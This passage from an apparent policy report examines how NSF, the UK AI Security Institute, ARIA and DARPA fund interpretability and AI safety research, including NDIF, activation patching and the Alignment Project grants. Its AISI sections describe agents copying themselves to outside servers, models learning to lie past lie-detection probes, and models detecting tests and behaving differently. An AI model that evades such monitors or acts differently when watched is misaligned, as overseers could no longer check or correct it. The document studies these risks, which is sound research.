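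NSF's examples of broader impacts range from better science teaching to national security, so almost any project can claim some. NSF expects researchers to carry out the activities they promise, but doubts that measuring the social effect of one small project would be meaningful. Grantees submit a report every year and a public summary at the end, but there is no equivalent of TrojAI's leaderboard. NSF delays further funding when reports are missing.

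In 2026 Ziyu Yao of George Mason University won $674,100 over five years through CAREER, NSF's scheme for early-career faculty, to study what happens inside language models when they write software. According to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026), Yao's team will investigate how models apply a programming language's syntax, recall knowledge and reason about a task. The team also plans to use AI to automate experiments that researchers now design by hand. For broader impacts, Yao offered new courses, public outreach and research places for undergraduates. NSF's criteria probably explain the courses and the outreach, but nothing in them would lead a researcher to choose mechanistic interpretability.

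Lily Weng of UC San Diego won a grant from one of NSF's core computing programmes for a different approach. Weng wants to build networks that are interpretable by design and to describe their decisions using concepts people recognise, according to UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*. NSF could fund both projects without choosing between their ideas of what it means to understand a network.

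### Two themed programmes

NSF's themed programmes keep the two criteria and add others. Two such programmes covered interpretability as part of a wider subject. Amazon co-funded Fairness in AI, and two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, co-funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The table compares the 2021 call for Fairness in AI with the 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which covered two rounds.

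| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $7.6 million | $20 million |
| Expected awards | 10 to 12 | About 9 in each round |
| Size of a project | $600,000 to $1 million, up to three years | Up to $1.5 million, up to four years |
| Extra sections in every proposal | Transformative research; embedding innovations in real systems; evaluation | Components; rationale; safety plan; validation |
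| Partner's role in choosing | None, and no access to proposals | Could observe the review and read proposals, but not decide |

NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked one of the extra sections. It also used the headings of those sections as selection criteria.

NSF listed explainability among the topics of interest for Fairness in AI, reasoning that explaining how a model reaches its conclusions can help show what makes it unfair. But fairness had to be the clear motive for every project. The lead researcher needed expertise in computer science. Applicants chose their own evaluation measures, as in the European Commission's 2021 call, but had to specify them.

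Amazon's influence came mostly after teams were selected. Teams had to release their code under a permissive open-source licence, which lets companies build the code into their own products. NSF ruled out licences that would require those companies to share the result. Teams that patented an invention had to license it to NSF and Amazon without charge. These terms affect what a team delivers more than what it studies. NSF and Amazon each committed $10 million to the whole programme, according to Pulse 2.0's *Amazon And NSF Are Committing $10 Million Each For Fairness In AI*. The sums in NSF's award database leave out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains, so they understate what each team received.

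The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program was narrower. A "learning-enabled system" is one that contains machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a power grid controller. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and provide a way to check it. Projects above $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF excluded research that would make systems safer only by making them more accurate. It also excluded defence against adversaries, which would probably have ruled out work on deliberately planted triggers, the problem TrojAI addressed.

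NSF mentioned interpretability in one sentence, which said that safety "may further require" new ways to reverse-engineer and inspect the internal logic of models, to find behaviour that testing from outside would miss. This is close to the inspector's reason for wanting to understand a network. But none of the four sections required in a proposal concerned interpretability. Specialists in control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines within safe limits, routinely write down assumptions and safety properties, but someone who studies the neurons of a language model would have had to invent a safety guarantee for the proposal.

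The awards followed the required sections much more than that sentence. When NSF announced the first 11 projects in 2023, worth $10.9 million, most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. Two dealt with generative AI, and none of the 11 summaries mentions interpreting the inside of a model. Many of the grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Science of Safe AI*, their report on the meeting, that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of software-controlled machines. The organisers invited outsiders from machine-learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion. The report still listed the role of interpretability in defending language models among its open questions.

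Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

### What two projects produced

NSF (2021) announced 11 winners under Fairness in AI. They had probably applied under the previous version of the call, which differed mainly in its budget limits. Only one project, "Towards Adaptive and Interactive Post Hoc Explanations", is mainly about explanation. It set out to help users of decision-support systems in education, health care and hiring understand how those systems work.

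TalkToModel, a program that explains a model through conversation, fits that description closely, though this does not prove that the grant paid for it. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem that people often do not know which explanation method to use. If a nurse asks how important body mass index is to a model's diabetes predictions for patients over 30, a language model translates the question into commands such as "keep patients over 30" and "rank this feature". The program then runs several explanation methods, automatically checks how faithfully each one matches the model's behaviour, and answers with the most faithful.

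TalkToModel's weak point was translating questions into commands. On three sets of test questions, the best language model produced exactly the right commands between 64 and 77 per cent of the time. In a trial, health-care workers and graduate students in machine learning each answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with an ordinary dashboard. Of the health-care workers, 82 per cent found TalkToModel easier and 73 per cent said they would be more likely to use it in future, compared with only 54 per cent of the students. Slack and colleagues also found that people worked more effectively with it. But the program can look up the answers to the questions they were asked, such as "is glucose more important than age for this patient?" The trial therefore shows that people could get an explanation out of the system, but gives less evidence about whether they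 could then predict what the model would do.

Deep-REAL, a group at the University of Delaware, won a four-year, $1.5 million award under the safety programme in 2024 for work on self-driving cars. On its project page, *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, the group promises models with "valid rationales", meaning that they are right for the right reasons. It has since built a dataset of more than 4,000 rationales for the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It has also released software that trains models to make correct predictions for correct reasons, and a tool that uses human concepts to detect when a model is likely to fail.

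Little of this work on explanations concerns driving; the papers deal with everyday photographs and, in one case, tumours. The group also won $599,411 from an NSF core programme to pursue nearly the same idea in scientific computing, according to Deep-REAL's *Double-correct Prediction in Sciences*. The safety programme seems to have determined only the application that the group attached to its idea.

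A project of that size had to include experiments on an actual system. This requirement may also have helped determine who won, since a group without a vehicle would have found it hard to promise such experiments. Weisong Shi, one of the project's leaders, had been building a testbed with three autonomous vehicles since arriving at Delaware in 2022. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2024), Shi credits the testbed for two research grants, apparently including this one.

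### Why NSF paid for a shared facility

In May 2024 NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build NDIF. David Bau leads the project. DARPA had helped fund his earlier work on editing what networks have learned.

NDIF addresses the difficulty of studying large language models from the inside. To do this, a researcher has to read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. Companies that sell access to their models return the answers but not the activations. Researchers can read the activations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the largest of these are too big for most university laboratories to run. Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. To hold them in memory, a laboratory would need at least 11 high-end processors with 80 gigabytes each,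 as well as engineers who can run one model across all of them.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability and looked up the MMLU score of the largest model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent still used models that scored below 40 per cent, although much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering were part of the reason. Some researchers may also have preferred small models because they are quicker to work with and easier to analyse.

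In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Bau compares NDIF to running an AI "with its head stuck in an MRI machine", except that scientists can read every neuron at every moment.

### How NNsight runs an experiment on a remote model

NDIF keeps large models loaded on its own machines, and many researchers use the same copy at once. They reach it through NNsight, a free software library. An experiment goes through these steps:

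1. The user writes ordinary Python code on a laptop, stating which activations to read, which to change and what to calculate from them. The laptop holds an outline of the model but not its weights.
2. NNsight does not carry out the instructions yet. It records them as a graph, in which each node is either a value or an operation, and the links show which values each operation needs.
3. NNsight sends this graph to NDIF as a small text file.
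4. NDIF joins the graph to the model's own chain of calculations and runs the two together. Some links carry values out of the model and into the experiment, and others carry the experiment's results back into the model.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the user marked for saving.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a user cannot read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

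In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues prompt a small Llama model with "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to the value 10. The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code.

A more informative experiment replaces an activation with one from another run, a technique called activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the next word should be "John". A researcher who wants to know where the model keeps track of this can measure how strongly it prefers one name:

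d = score for "Mary" − score for "John"

Suppose d is 3 for the original sentence and −2 for the changed one. The researcher runs the changed sentence again, but at the last word, in one layer, pastes in the activation from the original. Now d is 1. The share of the difference that this one activation restores is:

(1 − (−2)) ÷ (3 − (−2)) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

The activation therefore carries much of the information about who should receive the drink. (The scores in this example are invented.) Repeating the test for every layer shows where the information matters most. Meng, Bau and colleagues used the same kind of test to find where a model retrieves a fact.

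NDIF can calculate d on its own machines and send back a single number for each test. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models among volunteers' computers, has to send the activations to the user, who changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found the two systems about equally fast when nobody intervened, but NDIF significantly faster for patching. Communication adds a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was slower than a laboratory's own machine for small models, but it was faster for those with 3 billion weights or more. Users also don't have to wait for a model to load.

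Strangers can safely share one model because each experiment changes only the user's own run, not the stored weights. Anthropic had a similar internal tool by 2021, Garçon, which let researchers run any code on a model, so each researcher needed a separate copy. Company researchers could therefore do this kind of work on large models about three years before NSF funded a public equivalent.

### Use and funding

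In spring 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama 3.1 405B, the smaller language models gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among the models NDIF hosted. Users can also ask NDIF to load other models, including versions saved partway through training. NDIF reported that more than 100 universities and laboratories had used it and that it had more than 1,000 research citations.

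The citations tend to overstate use of the facility. NNsight also works on a researcher's own computer, so a paper can cite it without using the shared machines, and a paper can cite NNsight or the facility without using either. The publications listed under Northeastern University's award, *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, date from 2022 to early 2024, before it was made, and show what qualified Bau's group to build the facility. A count of experiments run on models too large for the user's own laboratory would be much better evidence that NDIF made new research possible.

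NDIF mainly uses computers that belong to DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois that NSF also funds. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* said the cluster would triple the centre's computing capacity for AI. NDIF also draws on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors give researchers computing time, data and models. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams by early 2026. Most of them worked on subjects far from interpretability, such as crop pests and cancer treatment. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR.

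NSF funds NDIF through a cooperative agreement and releases the money in stages. It had committed $6.19 million of the $9 million by August 2025, up from $1.61 million at the start, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The agreement is due to run until 30 April 2028. Bau's laboratory also received a private grant from Open Philanthropy in 2024, of about $1.1 million over two years, for research on interpreting language models, according to the funder's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

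### What a facility steers

NDIF does not prescribe research questions or a test that results must pass. One user can look for the neurons behind a model's lies while another studies how a model represents grammar, and neither has to show NSF that a doctor or an analyst would find the result useful. A facility still makes some kinds of research cheaper, and people tend to do more of those.

NDIF makes it cheaper to read and change a model's activations. It doesn't help psychologists study whether explanations improve people's decisions, and it is little help to researchers who want to design a more interpretable kind of network and train it from scratch. NNsight can handle some training, but a shared model is poorly suited to long training runs.

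The facility also favours open-weight models because it has no access to the closed models that companies sell. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation. They argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without giving away their weights, and encourage them to do so. Even for open models, users need permission from the company that released the model, so a developer can use its licence to decide who does the research.

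NDIF is only partly responsible for this. Yao's grant does not require particular models, yet Yao's team mainly studies open-weight ones, whose internals scientists can access. The methods were also common before NDIF existed. Interpretability researchers were already inserting their own code between the steps of a network, and NDIF's designers built NNsight around that practice.

On this view, the facility widens researchers' choices. Before it existed, a laboratory could study only the models it could afford to run, which also steered research, though no official had intended it. A student with a laptop can now run the same experiment on a model with 405 billion weights as on one with 8 billion. The argument is persuasive about model size but less so about keeping up with the field, because the largest model on NDIF's list dates from 2024.

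Repeating Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey on recent papers could show whether university researchers have moved to larger models, and whether those who use NDIF have moved further than those who do not. The number of weights in a model, compared with what the laboratory could have run by itself, would now be a fairer measure than the model's test score. Small models have improved so much that researchers could study one that scores above 40 per cent without using a shared facility.

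## Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on policy. Unlike the European Commission and NSF, which mostly fund other people's research, AISI also does its own. AISI's researchers help applicants plan their projects and then stay in touch with those who receive grants.

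AISI's first two grant schemes, described in its *Grants*, had little to do with how models work inside. The Systemic Safety Grants provided about £4 million in total to 20 projects, according to Cummings (2026). The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, and the much larger Alignment Project in July.

| Scheme | Announced | Size of a grant | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Protect society from failures of AI in places such as hospitals, markets and energy grids |
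| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Answer open questions in AI security, such as how to stop misuse and protect safeguards |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more | Reduce the risks from AI systems that do not act as people intend |

For the Challenge Fund, AISI asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders ask applicants so directly whether their research depends on the grant. But any applicant can say that it does, and AISI would find this hard to check. The five selection criteria for the Alignment Project do not include this condition.

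### What the Alignment Project asked for

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. AISI labels these "AI Control" and "AI Alignment". For example, if a coding agent might try to copy itself to an outside server, control research would look for ways to detect and block the copying, while alignment research would look for ways to train an agent that never tries.

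Both questions are about understanding a model as a means to an end. AISI's alignment team works from sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. When it published its own research agenda, AISI explained that the team looks for gaps in these arguments and tries to turn them into well-defined problems for specialists in existing fields. In the Alignment Project's agenda, AISI also deliberately favours areas it believes safety researchers underrate. That may be one reason why interpretability, which was already popular, is only one section of a long list.

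AISI's *Interpretability* sets four problems, the first of which is lie detection. Existing detectors are often linear probes trained to estimate whether a model is lying. AISI wants to know whether such a probe would still work on a more capable model, and what happens if developers train a model against it. Training that penalizes a model whenever the probe flags a lie might stop the model from lying, or might teach it to lie in a way that the probe misses.

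AISI also asks what these probes detect, which extends the problem of faithfulness from explanations to detectors. A probe meant to track a model's beliefs could instead be tracking its estimate of the user's beliefs. These usually match on simple test questions, so the probe would score well in testing but fail when a model deceived someone.

Another problem is whether today's methods will still work as AI changes. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, and the features they find can have unexpected exceptions. For instance, a feature that seems to respond to every word beginning with "s" may not respond to "short", because another feature responds to that word instead. Researchers usually work out what a feature means from the words that activate it, which would be harder with a model that does much of its reasoning without words. AISI suggests testing the methods on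 superhuman chess programs, whose concepts may be unfamiliar to any human.

AISI also wants reliable ways to change a model's internal activity while it runs. An evaluator could use them to stop a model from detecting a test, or to bring out hidden abilities. The last problem is whether a model contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. If so, developers could train it on those situations before release.

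DARPA's analyst in 2016 needed reasons for a recommendation from a system that was not trying to mislead anyone. AISI is concerned with models that might try to mislead people, so it can't take a model's own account of its reasons at face value. The results are also now for an evaluator who must decide whether to trust the model at all, rather than a user who must act on one output. A detector that reports a 97 per cent chance that a model is lying could be very useful to this evaluator even if it gives no reasons. None of the listed problems involves testing explanations on users.

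### Sixty projects from 800 applications

Applicants began with a short expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem and 500 on deliverables and timing. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

- Relevance: the research fits the project's objectives, and preferably one of its priority areas.
- Feasibility: the team can reach its goals with the time and money it requests.
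- Innovation: the work goes beyond incremental improvements.
- Actionability: the project has tangible outputs and a route to practical use.
- Capability: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver.

A proposal had to meet all five criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The fourth would be difficult for a researcher who wants to know how a language model represents grammar but has no safety use in mind. That researcher could more easily apply to NSF or run the experiment on NDIF.

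AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026).

AISI gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an expert who spent about three weeks helping to refine the proposal. Sponsors could comment on the method as well as the budget. They did not sit on the independent final panel, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". But sponsors had also reviewed the expressions of interest, and about 700 applications were removed at that stage, compared with only 41 at the panel stage.

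The 41 unsuccessful teams would make a good comparison group for measuring AISI's influence, because they had the same help with their plans as the winners but not the money. If they carried out similar projects anyway, the application process would account for more of AISI's influence than the grant. Mancuso and Broström drew this distinction in their study of Swedish grants.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones. Teams typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, and AISI checks their final reports against the agreed outcomes. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. This is close supervision for a grant, but each team agrees its own milestones, and AISI has not set a common test like TrojAI's. Deliverables can be papers, code or prototypes.

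In February 2026 both AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason there, but a shortage of money is plausible. In February it had described £27 million as the total available for alignment research, and according to the later notice the first round alone awarded more than that, which would leave little for another.

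### How many projects study a model's internals?

AISI's announcement describes three of the 60 projects to illustrate their range. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, describes its own. In the table, a project counts as mainly interpretability research if its central method is to read or change a model's internal activity.

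| Project | Leaders | Central method | Mainly interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, ELLIS Institute | Probing and steering models, with new benchmarks | Yes |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a non-profit organisation | A new kind of AI system with readable reasoning | No |
| Precision optimisation | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A more predictable training procedure | No |
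| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Economic models of incentives and memory | No |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy, Stanford | A theory of how training can go wrong | No |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy, Stanford | A study of the data needed to capture people's preferences | No |

Of the six projects that AISI and the winners' institutions chose to publicise, one counts as research on explaining or interpreting AI, and only on a generous reading, because it also includes benchmarks and training methods. A looser rule that counted any attempt to make an AI system's reasoning easier to inspect would add Scientist AI. The publicised projects are not a fair sample, so the share among all 60 could be quite different. They do fit AISI's description of the whole group, which emphasises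 mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

The ELLIS project is about models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only in tests, a good test result is weak evidence of what it will do after release. The grant pays for five researchers to work on this full time for two years.

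One common technique begins with two sets of prompts, one from tests and one from ordinary conversations. Researchers run the model on both and record the activations in one layer, then subtract one average from the other:

c = (average activation on test prompts) − (average activation on ordinary prompts)

The result, c, is a direction in the model's internal activity. To probe a new prompt, they measure how far its activation a points in that direction by calculating a · c. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation as the model runs:

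a′ = a + α · c

A positive α should make the model act more as if it were in a test, and a negative α less.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 2) on ordinary ones, so c is (2, −1). The averages score 5 and 0, so a sensible cut-off is 2.5, halfway between them. A new prompt with the activation (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5, so the probe classifies it as a test. Steering with α = −0.5 changes the activation to (1.5, 2), which scores 1. This is below the cut-off, so the model's internal activity now resembles that of an ordinary conversation, although the prompt is the same.

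An evaluator could then compare the model's behaviour with and without steering. If the model refuses a harmful request without steering but agrees to it with steering, its refusal may have depended on recognising the test. The steering may instead have damaged something else, such as the model's ability to recognise harm. AISI acknowledges in its agenda that nobody has yet shown such interventions to be reliable.

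*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes and steering to six open-weight models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights. It also examined versions of one model family from four stages of training to see how each stage affects awareness of being tested. It used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge how far the models put this awareness into words. Both measurements are necessary because a model could detect that it is being tested without saying so.

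A probe may also pick up something more superficial. Test questions often have a recognisable format, such as four numbered answers, and a direction that separates them from conversations might represent only that format. Researchers are debating this, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a paper whose title is a question about whether evaluation awareness is "just format sensitivity".

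It also cites a study by Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem that measured and steered test awareness. They posted it in May 2025, two months before the Alignment Project opened. AISI's interpretability agenda cites Abdelnabi's 2025 work three times and Geiping's once. AISI seems to have described a problem partly by citing people already working on it, and then funded them. The team already had its topic, but the grant probably let it do much more of this research.

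AISI's agenda separates established problems from questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work, so a subtler influence would be fairly easy to spot. Detecting and preventing test awareness is an established problem. One of the new questions is whether researchers could reword a prompt until the model's internal signs of test awareness fade, instead of steering the model. If the ELLIS team takes up this question, that will be better evidence of AISI's influence than the topic of the grant. In February 2026 the team promised open-source benchmarks, probing methods, steering code and recipes for training models with known faults.

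### Readable reasoning and predictable training

LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is trying to build a system called Scientist AI that is easier to inspect from the start. One of its two main ideas is to keep track of where information came from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary language model might read "this drug is safe" in an advertisement and in a medical review and learn the same sentence from both. Scientist AI should be able to treat the advertisement's claim as something a seller said. This may also make it less likely to copy manipulative behaviour from human writing.

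The other idea is to divide the reasoning between two components that communicate in ordinary language, one proposing hypotheses and the other checking them. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own. This design is closer to Rudin's approach of building readable models than to searching for features in an existing network. But each component could still reach its conclusions through internal steps that never appear in the messages, so someone would have to test whether changing a message changes the result.

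Silverstein and Ganguli's project is about how models are trained. Ordinary training resembles a ball rolling downhill with friction, where height represents the model's error. The ball settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and spends a predictable share of its time in each region.

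If researchers could calculate that training would lead a model to learn a shortcut 30 per cent of the time instead of learning the task properly, they might adjust the training to make the shortcut rarer. The project will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether such predictions give researchers this kind of control. Success would help explain why a model turned out as it did, but not which of its parts cause a given behaviour. Like the ELLIS project, this one extends a method its leaders already had. AISI's announcement of the grants described plans for both projects but reported no findings.

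### AI companies as funders

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) backed the Alignment Project from the beginning, alongside the British funders UKRI and ARIA and several private ones. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when £12 million in new contributions brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The UK announcements do not list amounts for Anthropic or Microsoft.

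The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, joined the fund at its launch, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026. The announcements name them as partners but do not state how much either government contributed, so they do not show whether Britain provides most of the money.

AI companies are helping to pay for research on the faults of their own products, which could create a conflict of interest. A good lie detector might show that a company's model deceives its users. A company with a say in the awards could favour projects that improve its products over those that might embarrass it. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also linked the new funding to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology.

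OpenAI said that its money does not influence selection and only lets more "already-vetted, high-quality projects" go ahead. AISI announced OpenAI's contribution and the 60 winners together, which supports this claim. AISI also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

AISI's published guidance allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. The US National Science Foundation was stricter and gave Amazon and Open Philanthropy no part in choosing projects. AISI keeps research sponsors off the final panel, which protects applicants from favouritism by its own experts but not from pressure by companies.

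AISI says that its advisory board guides the project's direction and research focus. One adviser, Zico Kolter, was also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted in 2025. Another is Bengio, whose organisation won a grant. These ties don't show that anyone interfered with a decision, and few experts in such a small field are without them. But AISI could easily publish who withdrew from which decisions.

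Companies might also influence what happens to the results. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funding source, and that projects with venture capital, where investors receive a share of the company, might face extra restrictions. Universities and non-profit bodies normally receive grants. Grantees own their inventions but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others.

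Anthropic has probably influenced the interpretability agenda more through its research than through its money. AISI's main examples of ambitious interpretability are three Anthropic papers from 2023 to 2025, and AISI's idea of AI agents that diagnose faults in other models builds on a report about Anthropic's Claude 4. Any competent list of problems in this area would cite Anthropic's work, regardless of who funded the list.

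The argument for company money is that it pays for a good deal of research that might not otherwise happen. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project began with about $20 million. Business Today (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that outside researchers can explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. Grantees can also discuss their work with AISI's alignment researchers, which may be as useful as the money to a mathematician or economist who is new to AI safety.

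AISI lists cloud computing and API credits among the benefits of its grants, but these leave a large gap for interpretability research. Researchers can use cloud computing to study the internals of open-weight models, while API credits give them only the answers of closed ones. They therefore can't check whether a lie detector works on the newest closed models unless the companies provide access to the models' activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had encouraged them to do.

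### ARIA and mathematical guarantees

When the Alignment Project opened, the UK government was already funding a different approach to AI safety through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024, had £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's initial budget.

Safeguarded AI aimed to obtain mathematical guarantees about what an AI system does, without first having to understand how it works inside. For example, an AI system might schedule power stations. Engineers write a mathematical model of the electricity grid and set a requirement, such as a maximum load for each line. The AI proposes a schedule, and a separate program checks whether it meets the requirement in every situation that the model allows. If the check fails, the grid does not use the schedule.

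Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a probe's score because it covers every case in the model, not just a sample of tests. But it applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate. The method also needs a requirement that can be stated precisely, which is feasible for the load on a power line but much harder for "do not deceive the user". AISI hopes that interpretability will help with requirements of the harder kind.

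The two programmes overlap. At the launch of the Alignment Project, ARIA's Nora Ammann said she hoped for joint work on "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances" for advanced AI. Two of the Alignment Project's advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, have said they favour provable guarantees because a safeguard has to withstand attack or strong pressure from training. Their presence may be another reason for the emphasis on theory.

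ARIA launched Safeguarded AI under a research theme called Mathematics for Safe AI, but its *Funded projects* now places the programme under a broader theme, Trust Everything, Everywhere, alongside another programme, Scaling Trust. The teams ARIA lists still include specialists in formal verification and in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Others work on how safeguarded AI systems would fit into society.

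## AI Forge and the return of interpretability to US defence funding

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. One sentence of the plan called for a DARPA-led programme to advance AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. DARPA and NSF announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), it brings together universities, government agencies and "frontier" AI companies, which build the most capable models.

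### The case for federal money

The month before the plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists published *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo in which Kraprayoon (2025) argued for this kind of spending. Kraprayoon wrote that companies and government need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure before they can benefit fully from them, and proposed research on how to understand and evaluate unexpected AI behaviour, secure AI hardware and prepare for a world with many AI agents. Interpretability was only part of the proposal, and the timing doesn't show that the memo influenced the plan.

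In *AI Forge*, the report that lists the programme's research challenges, DARPA writes that the military needs AI that can work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise and meet strict certification standards. The agency argues that companies underfund research on these problems because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, made the same point at a conference in August 2026, where one of his slide headings said that the market "will not solve this organically" (*Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge, 2026).

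This argument is more convincing for research on failures of military systems than for research on models' internals. Anthropic and other companies already study which parts of a model cause its behaviour, and they have commercial reasons to find faults in their products. They have much less reason to work out why a military system failed after two weeks in the field. The better argument for publicly funding research on models' internals may be that university researchers could independently check what companies report about their own models.

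Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has since urged Congress to build on AI Forge. It argues that better ways of checking AI would let people trust AI tools enough to use them to protect infrastructure from attack.

### One abstract per university

AI Forge funds short, university-led research projects that DARPA calls Project Ventures. DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects lasting up to one year and receiving $750,000 to $3 million or higher, with several awards expected each year. The first round had a lower limit of $1.5 million per project, including overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform.

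Five awards at that limit would cost $7.5 million plus computing, and probably only some would fund interpretability. For the XAI programme, DARPA had expected to spend about $6 million to $24 million a year for four years on explanation alone.

The request for information went out on the day of the announcement and gave universities three weeks to describe their expertise and rank the three research areas by interest. Nearly 130 responded, according to the programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*. Riverside Research, which runs the selection process for the government, then invited proposals. GovSignals describes the steps:

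1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages, which addresses one challenge.
2. A governing council chooses some of the teams for a "Pitch Day".
3. The teams present their projects, and the council picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it, according to Marge's slides. The published steps do not mention the outside reviewers NSF normally relies on. NSF appears to take part through its directorate for technology and partnerships, whose head spoke for the agency in NSF's announcement.

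Because of the one-abstract limit, a university with strong groups in both interpretability and computer security can put only one of them forward as lead in each round. University administrators therefore make the first selection, before DARPA reads any abstracts, and they may favour the group with better military contacts. Researchers can get round the limit by joining another university's team.

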